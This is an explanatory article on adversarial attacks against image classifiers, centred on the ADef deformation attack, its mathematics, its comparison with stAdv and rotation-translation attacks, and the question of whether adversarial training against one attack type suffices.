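# Deformation attacks on image classifiers and the limits of adversarial training against a single attack

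## What are adversarial attacks and adversarial training, and what is the claim?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label, although a person would still recognise the picture. The best-known attacks slightly brighten some pixels and darken others. A deformation attack instead moves the pixels, with their colours, often by less than the width of one pixel. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. In 2018 three mathematicians concluded from the success of one deformation attack that training against a single kind of attack might not be enough. The strength of that conclusion depends on how a few terms are defined.

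### Scores, labels and boundaries

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour picture, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier with $L$ possible labels turns that list, $x$, into $L$ scores, $F_1(x), \dots, F_L(x)$. The label is whichever has the largest score:

$$\mathcal{K}(x) = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,L} F_k(x).$$

Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits, so $L$ is 10, and for an image of a 4 it gives the label 9 the second-highest score. The answer stays "4" as long as $F_4$ is larger than $F_9$. The decision boundary between 4 and 9 consists of the images for which these two labels tie for the highest score. An attacker tries to move the image across this or another decision boundary. High accuracy on ordinary test images does not show how close those images are to a boundary.

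Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. ImageNet contains larger photographs with 1,000 labels, which experimenters usually scale and crop to 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, and an ImageNet image at the larger size is a list of 268,203.

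### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give $x + r$ a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. This method produced misclassified images for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

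Random noise is far less effective than an adversarial attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore lie in small regions that random sampling will rarely hit, which is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined them by small changes that are intentionally the worst possible. Theorists are still studying why two pictures that look identical to a person can get different labels, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from this puzzle.

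Whether an altered image counts as adversarial depends on what a human observer sees in it. If an attacker redraws a 4 until it is a 9, a network that answers "9" is correct. A person can't judge each image during optimisation, so researchers use a measurable substitute for human judgment.

### Norms, perturbation sets and budgets

The usual substitute is a norm, a single number for the size of the change $r$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes of all the pixel values. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. Here are three changes to an image of three greyscale pixels:

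| Change to the three pixels | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| (0, −1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

In the top two rows, the uniform brightening is the larger change under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ but the smaller one under $\ell_\infty$. The bottom row shows the change when a single bright dot moves one pixel to the right, from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). This looks like a very small change to a person, but in the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1.

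A perturbation set is the collection of all the changes that an attacker may make, and the budget, $\varepsilon$, fixes its size. With an $\ell_\infty$ set, every pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (the budget is written as a fraction because pixel values are originally whole numbers up to 255). For ImageNet, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used 4/255, following the public benchmark RobustBench. A budget can be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

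The perturbation set doesn't have to be defined by a norm on pixel values. For a deformation attack, the natural set contains every deformation that moves no pixel further than a stated distance, so the budget is a number of pixels. The two kinds of set overlap, since a very slight movement across a soft edge changes the colours only slightly. But the moving dot is far outside the $\ell_\infty$ set at any sensible budget.

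### What the attacker knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, requires anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to justify any norm bound. The perturbation set describes the capabilities. Researchers usually label the attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Researchers make the strong assumption of white-box access to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

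A black-box attacker can still build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. They often do when both networks have ordinary training and no defence, but much less often when the target is defended. Djilani and colleagues report that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest attacks of this sort, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a network with a defence from 2020.

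### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box attack with pixel noise. It relies on the loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ of the image $x$ too little weight. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. PGD raises it by adjusting the image, with the weights held still:

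1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. If the step has left the perturbation set, return to the nearest point inside it. Then repeat from step 2.

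In symbols, for an $\ell_\infty$ set $\mathcal{S}$, with $\Pi$ for the return to the set:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.50 can end anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. If a step takes it to 0.81, the attack resets it to 0.80. Mądry and colleagues ran 40 such steps of 0.01 on MNIST. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

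Attacks that follow the gradient in this way are first-order attacks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would do much better. The conjecture applies only to attacks that search the same set of allowed perturbations.

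### Adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. The formulation now in general use is that of Mądry and colleagues, who wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that increases the loss most for a given image. The outer part is the training, which chooses the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data (the $\mathbb{E}$). In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch, updates the weights on the attacked versions with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies updating the weights at the worst-case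 image, but it requires smooth functions and exact maxima, and neural networks satisfy neither condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily.

Adversarial training made the networks much more robust. On MNIST, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM alone, while the adversarially trained one scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest version of PGD tested. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. An undefended network of the same kind scored 95.2% on clean images, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

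The attack used in the inner part must be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks became robust to FGSM but had no robustness to PGD, even though both attacks are limited to the same set of perturbations.

If the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{S}$ is small enough, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network. The formula does not include changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so it gives no guarantee about them, even when they are of the same type and only slightly larger. For example, the MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just above 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) note in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that defences fitted to one type of change typically offer no guarantees against others. Such defences may well give some protection against other types, but finding out how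 much takes an experiment.

Even for changes inside the set, the guarantee holds only for the ideal solution. A real network's robustness can only be estimated by testing, unless someone supplies a certificate, which is a proof that no change in the set alters the label of a given input. NIST describes many of the field's defences as empirical and limited, and says they are used because they appear to work.

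### Success rate and robust accuracy

Papers on attacks tend to report a success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network still gets right under attack. The conversion needs the accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

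Out of 1,000 test images, the CIFAR-10 network above would label 873 correctly before the attack and 458 after it. The attack changes 415 of the 873 correct labels from right to wrong, which is a success rate of 47.5%. The network's robust accuracy is 45.8%, because it still labels 458 of all 1,000 images correctly. The two percentages don't add up to 100% because the success rate leaves out the 127 images that the network mislabelled before the attack.

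Papers define attack success differently. Djilani and colleagues count every changed prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another, so their success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only for a network with perfect clean accuracy. They also stress that an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused errors on more images. The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, where a network's misleading gradients weaken the attack and make the network look more robust than it is.

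### The claim

In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) introduced an algorithm that searches for small deformations, and reported that it fooled image classifiers about 99% of the time. The work grew out of Gauksson's master's thesis and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. The claim is made in one sentence of the conclusion, which says that the result "suggests that networks are vulnerable to different types of attacks" and that simply training on "a specific class of adversarial examples might not form a sufficient defense strategy".

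That sentence combines three claims that need different support. The first, that small deformations fool networks, is a repeatable measurement. The second, that networks are therefore open to several kinds of attack, follows if deformations really differ in kind from pixel noise, and the moving dot suggests that they can. The third, that training on one kind of attack may not suffice, is about networks *after* adversarial training, but the 99% figure comes only from undefended networks. Alaifari and colleagues had tested no others when they first wrote the sentence, and added adversarially trained MNIST networks for the ICLR version.

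The hedges "suggests" and "might not" make the claim vague and therefore easy to defend, as does the word "sufficient", which depends on what the defence is supposed to stop. If a sufficient defence must guarantee protection against every small change that a person would overlook, then training on one perturbation set is insufficient almost by definition, and no experiment with deformations was needed to show it. A more interesting reading is that a network that has learned to resist pixel noise will still be fooled by deformations. Whether that is true could depend on the dataset.

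## How does a deformation attack find its deformation?

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a deformation attack has to choose a direction and a distance for each, which leaves too many combinations to try them all. ADef, the algorithm behind the 99% figure, instead repeats a short calculation a few times. Most of this calculation comes from an older attack that uses pixel noise, to which ADef adds one application of the chain rule.

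### The deformed image

A deforming field $\tau$ consists of one arrow per pixel. To build the deformed image, go through its positions one at a time. At position $(s,t)$, follow the arrow to the point $(s,t)+\tau(s,t)$ in the original picture and copy the colour from there:

$$x^{\tau}(s,t) = \xi\big((s,t)+\tau(s,t)\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the original image $x$ turned into a continuous surface, with a colour at every point and not only at the pixel centres. The arrows point to where the colour comes from, so if every arrow points one pixel to the right, the picture shifts one pixel to the left.

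Most arrows end between pixel centres, so the attack needs a rule for the colours in between. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation, which *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives in full. The rule takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, giving each one the weight $(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are its horizontal and vertical distances from the end of the arrow. If an arrow ends 0.3 of a pixel to the right of a pixel's centre and 0.5 below it, that pixel gets the weight 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, its right-hand neighbour gets 0.15, and the two pixels underneath get 0.35 and 0.15.

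The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a deformed pixel can't be brighter than the brightest of the four or darker than the darkest. A deformation therefore always keeps pixel values within the allowed range. Adding pixel noise can push values outside that range, so an attack that does this may have to clip them.

The displacement size is the length of the longest arrow:

$$\|\tau\|_T = \max_{s,t}\, \|\tau(s,t)\|_2 .$$

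The displacement size is the length of the longest arrow in the field. If that arrow goes 0.3 pixels across and 0.4 down, the displacement size is 0.5 pixels. Alaifari and colleagues set the budget at 3 pixels and counted any attack that needed a larger displacement as a failure. They also caution that displacement size is only a proxy for how different two pictures look. Arrows of any length within a patch of uniform white leave the picture unchanged, so two fields of very different sizes can give the same image.

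### DeepFool

ADef is based on DeepFool, a pixel-noise attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in *DeepFool* (2015). Unlike PGD, DeepFool sets no limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest one that reaches a decision boundary.

Let $l$ be the correct label and $k$ a wrong one, and define

$$f(x) = F_k(x) - F_l(x).$$

As long as the classifier prefers $l$ to $k$, $f$ is negative, and the attacker wants to raise it to zero. If $f$ is linear with weights $w$, the boundary is flat, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles:

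$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

Over short distances, a neural network's gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is a good substitute for $w$, even though the network isn't linear. DeepFool takes the step that would be right for the linear approximation, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the connection to Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. They also concede that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest change.

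DeepFool's changes were small. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, their $\ell_2$ norm averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for the single-step attack FGSM at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images.

### From pixel noise to deformations

ADef uses the same function $f$ but solves for the deforming field $\tau$. The score difference after the deformation is $g(\tau) = f(x^{\tau})$. With no deformation, $g(0) = f(x)$, which is negative. The attacker needs to know how $g$ changes under a very small field, and can work this out one pixel at a time.

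1. Give pixel $p$ a short arrow $\tau(p)$. Its colour changes by roughly the slope of the image at that point times the arrow, $\nabla\xi(p)\cdot\tau(p)$.
2. The classifier's gradient at that pixel, $\partial f/\partial x(p)$, converts the change of colour into a change of score.
3. Add up the changes over all the pixels, and over the colour channels if the picture has three.

The result is

$$g(\tau) \approx f(x) + \sum_p \alpha(p)\cdot\tau(p), \qquad \alpha(p) = \sum_{i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i(p)}\, \nabla \xi_i(p),$$

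where $i$ runs over the colour channels. The vectors $\alpha(p)$ together make up $D_0g$, the derivative of $g$ at the zero field. Each one is the gradient of the classifier times the gradient of the image. Backpropagation, the routine that also computes gradients in training, supplies the classifier's part, and differences between neighbouring pixels supply the image's part. Where the picture is flat the image's part vanishes, which is why the arrows gather at edges.

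To reach the boundary, the attacker sets the approximation to zero:

$$\sum_p \alpha(p)\cdot\tau(p) = -f(x).$$

This is a single equation. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels it has 178,802 unknowns, two for each arrow, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared arrow lengths, the least-squares solution:

$$\tau(p) = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_q \|\alpha(q)\|_2^2}\; \alpha(p).$$

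This is the smallest field that satisfies the equation. Any field can be treated as one long vector and split into a part parallel to $\alpha$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the field longer but adds nothing to the sum on the left of the equation, so the smallest field has no perpendicular part. The equation then fixes the length of the parallel part.

This is the DeepFool formula with $\alpha$ in place of $w$, apart from other differences in notation. The lecture slides *Adversarial deformations for DNNs* (Alberti, 2019) present both algorithms, whose steps correspond one to one.

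### A worked example

In a simple example, the image is a single row of five pixels that get steadily brighter from left to right, and the classifier is linear, with a score $f$ equal to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias of −0.6. Because the image has only one row, the arrows can only point right (positive) or left (negative).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
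| Value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image slope | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| α (weight × slope) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Arrow τ | 0 | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| New value | 0 | 0.283 | 0.467 | 0.783 | 1 |

The score before the attack is 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the classifier picks the correct label by a small margin. The squares of the α values add up to 0.1875. Dividing 0.1 by 0.1875 gives 0.533, and multiplying each α by 0.533 gives the arrows.

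Pixels 2 and 4 have positive weights, so they take their colour from slightly further right, where the row is brighter. Pixel 3 has a negative weight, so it takes its colour from the darker side. The new score is 0.283 − 0.467 + 0.783 − 0.6 = 0. No arrow is longer than about an eighth of a pixel.

A score of zero is a tie, so the attacker needs a score above zero. Lengthening every arrow by 20% gives (0, 0.16, −0.16, 0.16, 0), which raises the score to 0.02 and changes the label.

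DeepFool would have produced the same picture here, because the row brightens evenly and it too would change each of the three middle pixels by 0.033. In a real photograph the slope varies a lot from place to place, so the two attacks change different pixels.

### The sum of squares and the maximum

Each step of ADef minimises the sum of the squared arrow lengths, but the budget limits the length of the longest arrow. This makes no difference in the example because the three arrows that matter are equally long, but usually their lengths differ.

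Suppose only two pixels matter, with α values of 0.3 and 0.1, and the score has to rise by 0.1. The least-squares arrows have lengths 0.3 and 0.1, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Moving both pixels by 0.25 also raises the score by 0.1, since 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1, and it reduces the longest arrow from 0.3 to 0.25.

The step that minimises the largest displacement moves every pixel with a non-zero $\alpha(p)$ by the same distance, $-f(x)/\sum_q \|\alpha(q)\|_2$, in the direction of its own $\alpha(p)$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already given the corresponding step for pixel noise measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For deformations, the drawback of minimising the maximum is that a pixel with almost no influence on the score would move as far as one on a sharp edge, whereas least squares leaves it nearly still. Neighbouring pixels could also move the full distance in opposite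 directions.

Because of this mismatch, ADef may fail to fool a network within 3 pixels even when another deformation field of that size would succeed. Its success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with this budget could achieve.

### Smoothing

Even with least squares, the arrows in the example alternate between pointing right and left from one pixel to the next. In a photograph this could scramble fine detail, so ADef smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each arrow with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The filter's standard deviation, in pixels, determines how far the averaging reaches.

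Simply blurring the finished field would spoil the calculation, because the blurred arrows would no longer bring the score to zero. Alaifari and colleagues instead search only among fields that are already the output of the filter. Write $S$ for the filter, and look for a field of the form $\tau = Sv$. Because $S$ is symmetric, $\sum \alpha\cdot Sv$ equals $\sum S\alpha\cdot v$, so the least-squares solution for $v$ is the old formula with $S\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. Applying the filter once more turns $v$ into the deforming field:

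$$\tau = -\frac{f(x)}{\sum_q \|S\alpha(q)\|_2^2}\; S^2\alpha .$$

In the row of five pixels, a filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ can replace the Gaussian. Applied once, it turns α into (0.0625, 0.0625, 0, 0.0625, 0.0625). The formula then gives the field (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). The arrow of pixel 5 now points past the end of the row, but this doesn't affect the score because that pixel has a weight of 0. The middle pixels become 0.325, 0.55 and 0.825, and the score is again exactly zero.

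All the arrows now point the same way, but the longest is 0.3 pixels, more than twice as long as before. Pixel 3 moves in a direction that lowers the score, so the movement of pixels 2 and 4 has to offset that decrease.

Alaifari and colleagues also found that smoothing led to larger deformations on real images. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the average displacement size of the successful attacks was 0.53 pixels without smoothing, 0.60 with a filter of standard deviation 1, and 1.17 with a standard deviation of 8. In their main experiments, they used a mild filter, with a standard deviation of 1/2 on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

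### Repeating the step

The example needed only one step because both the classifier and the picture were linear. With a real network, the approximation holds only for short arrows, so ADef deforms the image, recomputes everything for the deformed image, and repeats until the label changes. This took an average of 9.8 steps on MNIST and about 4 on ImageNet.

The derivative is also unreliable around sharp details in the picture, such as the single bright dot (0, 1, 0). If the attack estimates the slope at the dot by comparing its left and right neighbours, it gets zero, so the formula predicts that an arrow there would have no effect. But an arrow of half a pixel would halve the brightness there. Later steps therefore have to correct the earlier ones.

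After $n$ steps, Alaifari and colleagues take the sum $\tau^* = \tau^{(1)} + \dots + \tau^{(n)}$ as the total field and compare its displacement size with the budget. The sum is an approximation because the second field sends a pixel to a slightly different place, where the first field's arrow may be slightly different too. The error is small when there are few steps and the fields are smooth.

Sometimes the steps get shorter and shorter and the image converges to the boundary without crossing it. The overshoot from the worked example fixes this by multiplying the total field by $1+\eta$ and applying it to the original image. DeepFool used $\eta = 0.02$. ADef uses much larger values, 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet.

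### Which wrong label?

So far the wrong label $k$ was fixed in advance, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose the one that is easiest to reach, which may not be the one with the second-highest score. Under the linear approximation, the distance to a label's boundary is the gap in scores divided by the length of the gradient. If a label scores 0.1 below the current one and the gradient has length 0.2, its boundary is 0.5 away. If another label scores 0.2 below but the gradient has length 1, its boundary is only 0.2 away.

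At each step, ADef computes a separate field for each candidate label and applies the one with the smallest displacement size, so the target label can change between steps. The length of the longest arrow affects the choice of label, but not the field computed for each label. On MNIST, the candidates were all nine wrong digits. On ImageNet, the only candidate was the label with the second-highest probability, because each candidate needs its own gradient and computing 999 gradients per step would be slow. As a result, some ImageNet deformations are probably larger than necessary.

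In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one wrong label in advance and keeps it. The rest of the algorithm is the same, but the deformation may have to be larger. Alberti shows a photograph of a fig that ADef turned into a "grocery store" with a displacement size of 0.897 pixels. Getting the label "gazelle" from the same photograph took 2.599 pixels, close to the limit of 3. This is only one photograph, and other targets may be easier.

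### What the attacker has to know

The formula contains the classifier's gradient, so ADef as published is a white-box attack. But an attacker can also estimate the gradient from the scores alone, by slightly changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change. Gauksson's master's thesis, *Adversarial perturbations and deformations for convolutional neural networks* (2017), did this to imitate a black-box attacker. An MNIST digit needs 784 extra queries for every gradient, but the thesis found that a simple reduction in the number of dimensions cut the queries considerably.

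### stAdv

While Alaifari and colleagues were writing their paper, they came across another deformation attack, the stAdv method of Xiao and colleagues. It also gives each pixel its own arrow, with the same convention that the arrow points to the source of the colour. Xiao and colleagues call the set of arrows a flow field. The difference is in the search. ADef heads for the boundary in a few steps from a formula, while stAdv hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser:

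$$\min_{\tau}\; \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x^{\tau}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{flow}(\tau).$$

(Xiao and colleagues write $\tau$ for the weight $\lambda$.) The adversarial loss measures how far the target label $k$ trails behind its strongest rival:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x^{\tau}) = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq k} F_i(x^{\tau}) - F_k(x^{\tau}),\; 0\Big).$$

Once the target label has caught up, this loss is zero and stays there. From then on the optimiser can lower the total only by reducing the other term, a penalty known as the total variation, which compares each arrow with those of the neighbouring pixels:

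$$\mathcal{L}_{flow}(\tau) = \sum_p \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \|\tau(p)-\tau(q)\|_2 .$$

The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate the curvature of the loss. This lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

Xiao and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the spatial transformation small. Strictly, the formula penalises only differences between neighbours. If all the arrows are the same, the penalty is zero however long they are. The row of five pixels shows how much this matters. Three different fields bring its score to exactly zero, and they rank differently under each measure (the total variation here counts each pair of neighbours once):

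| Field | Longest arrow | Sum of squares | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADef without smoothing: (0, 0.133, −0.133, 0.133, 0) | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.8 |
| ADef with smoothing: (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Uniform shift: (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 |

The field without smoothing is the best of the three by ADef's measure, and the uniform shift is the worst. stAdv's measure reverses the order. So "a small deformation" means something different in each paper, and a success rate for one attack doesn't apply to the other's perturbation set.

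stAdv has no budget, and the weight $\lambda$ has to do its work. Imagine that the target label trails by 2 and that overtaking requires a field with a total variation of 50. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty for that field is 2.5, so leaving the picture alone gives the lower total and the attack fails. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.5 and the attack goes through. Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. For a further set of examples they tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05 to find the least deformation that still fooled the network.

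### Fewer numbers to search over

An attack can also get smooth fields by moving a few control points and interpolating the movement of the rest of the picture. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), an attack on classifiers of radar images, does this with a thin-plate spline, which bends the picture like a thin sheet of metal so that each control point lands where the attacker wants it. The attacker searches over two coordinates per control point, and every field in the search is smooth.

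*AutoFFS* (2026) uses control points to plan facial feminisation surgery. It deforms a patient's scan until an ensemble of classifiers assigns the scan to the target class. The control points start with no displacement, and the optimiser moves them while the classifiers' weights stay fixed. The loss gives most weight to the classifier furthest from predicting the target class, and penalties on rapid variation keep the deformation physically plausible.

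At the far end is the rotation-translation attack, which has only three numbers to choose. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turn the whole image by an angle $\theta$ around its centre and then shift it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$. A pixel at $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, goes to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

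The attack could rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the gaps this left at the edges.

These are large movements by ADef's standard. A rotation of 30° moves the corner pixel of an MNIST digit by almost 10 pixels. To stay within a displacement size of 3, the attacker could turn the digit by no more than about 9°, and a 299 by 299 pixel photograph by no more than about 0.8°. But ADef can bend one stroke of a digit and leave the rest in place, which no rotation can do, so neither perturbation set contains the other.

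Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation and shift in three ways:

- **By gradient.** Start from a random choice of the three numbers and follow the gradient of the loss, for 200 steps of 1% of the allowed range. This needs white-box access, and it turns out to be unreliable for rotations and shifts.
- **By random draws.** Try $k$ random combinations and keep the one on which the network does worst. Engstrom and colleagues call this "worst-of-k" and mostly use $k = 10$.
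- **On a grid.** Try every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all, and look for a wrong label.

Random draws and the grid need only the network's outputs, so a black-box attacker can use them. The grid is practical because there are few parameters. With five values for each of the 1,568 numbers in an MNIST deforming field, a grid would have $5^{1568}$ points. However, even the small grid's angles are 2° apart and its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, so a network that classifies an image correctly at all 775 combinations could still fail at one in between.

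| Method | What it searches over | What it minimises or maximises | What access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | One arrow per pixel | Minimises the sum of squared arrow lengths at each step, on the way to the nearest boundary | Gradients, or very many queries to estimate them |
| stAdv | One arrow per pixel | Minimises the adversarial loss plus λ times the total variation | Gradients |
| *AutoFFS* | Displacements of control points | Minimises a loss over several classifiers plus smoothness penalties | Gradients |
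| Rotation-translation, by gradient | Three numbers | Maximises the network's loss within fixed ranges | Gradients |
| Rotation-translation, by random draws | Three numbers | Takes the worst of k draws | Outputs only |
| Rotation-translation, on a grid | Three numbers | Looks for any wrong label among 775 combinations | Outputs only |

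## Why can such small movements change a classifier's answer?

A classifier receives only pixel values, so a movement can affect its answer only by changing those values. At a sharp edge, moving the image by even half a pixel changes them a lot, and an attacker can choose how each pixel moves so that thousands of these changes push the score in the same direction. It is harder to explain why convolutional networks don't cancel this effect, since their designers meant them to tolerate small movements.

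### From distance to colour

As in the derivation of ADef, a short movement changes a pixel's value by about the slope of the image times the distance moved. At an edge where the value jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels, the slope is 1 per pixel, so a movement of half a pixel changes the value by 0.5. To stay within the CIFAR-10 noise budget of 8/255, a deformation could move such an edge by at most about 0.03 pixels.

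Small movements can change pixel values a lot. Alaifari and colleagues fooled two MNIST networks with deformations whose largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.75 and 0.77, while common budgets for pixel changes on MNIST run from 0.1 to 0.3. On ImageNet the averages were 0.20 and 0.19, about 25 times the budget of 2/255 that they cite as common. The ImageNet figures are probably lower because edges in a photograph are softer than those of a pen stroke.

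This comparison somewhat overstates the deformation's strength, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm ignores how many pixels change. Pixel noise can change every pixel, while a deformation leaves flat areas as they were. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, noise with a budget of 4/255 can change the values in each colour channel by a total of 89,401 × 4/255, or about 1,400. A half-pixel deformation changes a pixel on a soft edge, with a slope of 0.2 per pixel, by 0.1, so it must change about 14,000 such pixels, or 16% of the picture, to reach the same total. The two attacks would then be about equally powerful if the classifier gave every pixel the same weight.

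### How the edges add up

To fool a classifier, the changes of colour have to push its score in the same direction. Large changes alone aren't enough, as the experiments with random noise showed.

Suppose the score has to rise by $|f|$ to reach the decision boundary, and the picture has $n$ edge pixels, each with slope $s$ and a classifier weight of magnitude $w$. Move each of them a distance $d$ across its edge, in the direction that helps the attacker. Each pixel then raises the score by $w \cdot s \cdot d$, and together they raise it by $n \cdot w \cdot s \cdot d$. The displacement needed is

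$$d = \frac{|f|}{n\,w\,s}.$$

For the row of five pixels in the worked example, the formula gives 0.1/(3 × 1 × 0.25) = 0.133 pixels, the length of ADef's arrows.

Now suppose that each arrow points up or down the slope at random. About half of the pixels raise the score and half lower it, and the typical sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A random field therefore needs arrows about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long. With $|f| = 2$, $w = 0.05$ and $s = 0.4$, the displacements are:

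| Edge pixels | Arrows chosen by the attacker | Random arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 100 | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |
| 1,000 | 0.1 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| 10,000 | 0.01 pixels | 1 pixel |

(The linear approximation breaks down over distances of more than about a pixel, so the larger entries are only indicative.)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained pixel noise in the same way in 2014. Many tiny changes, all in the direction of the weights, add up to a large change in the classifier's output. In a deformation, the changes that add up are at edge pixels rather than at all pixels.

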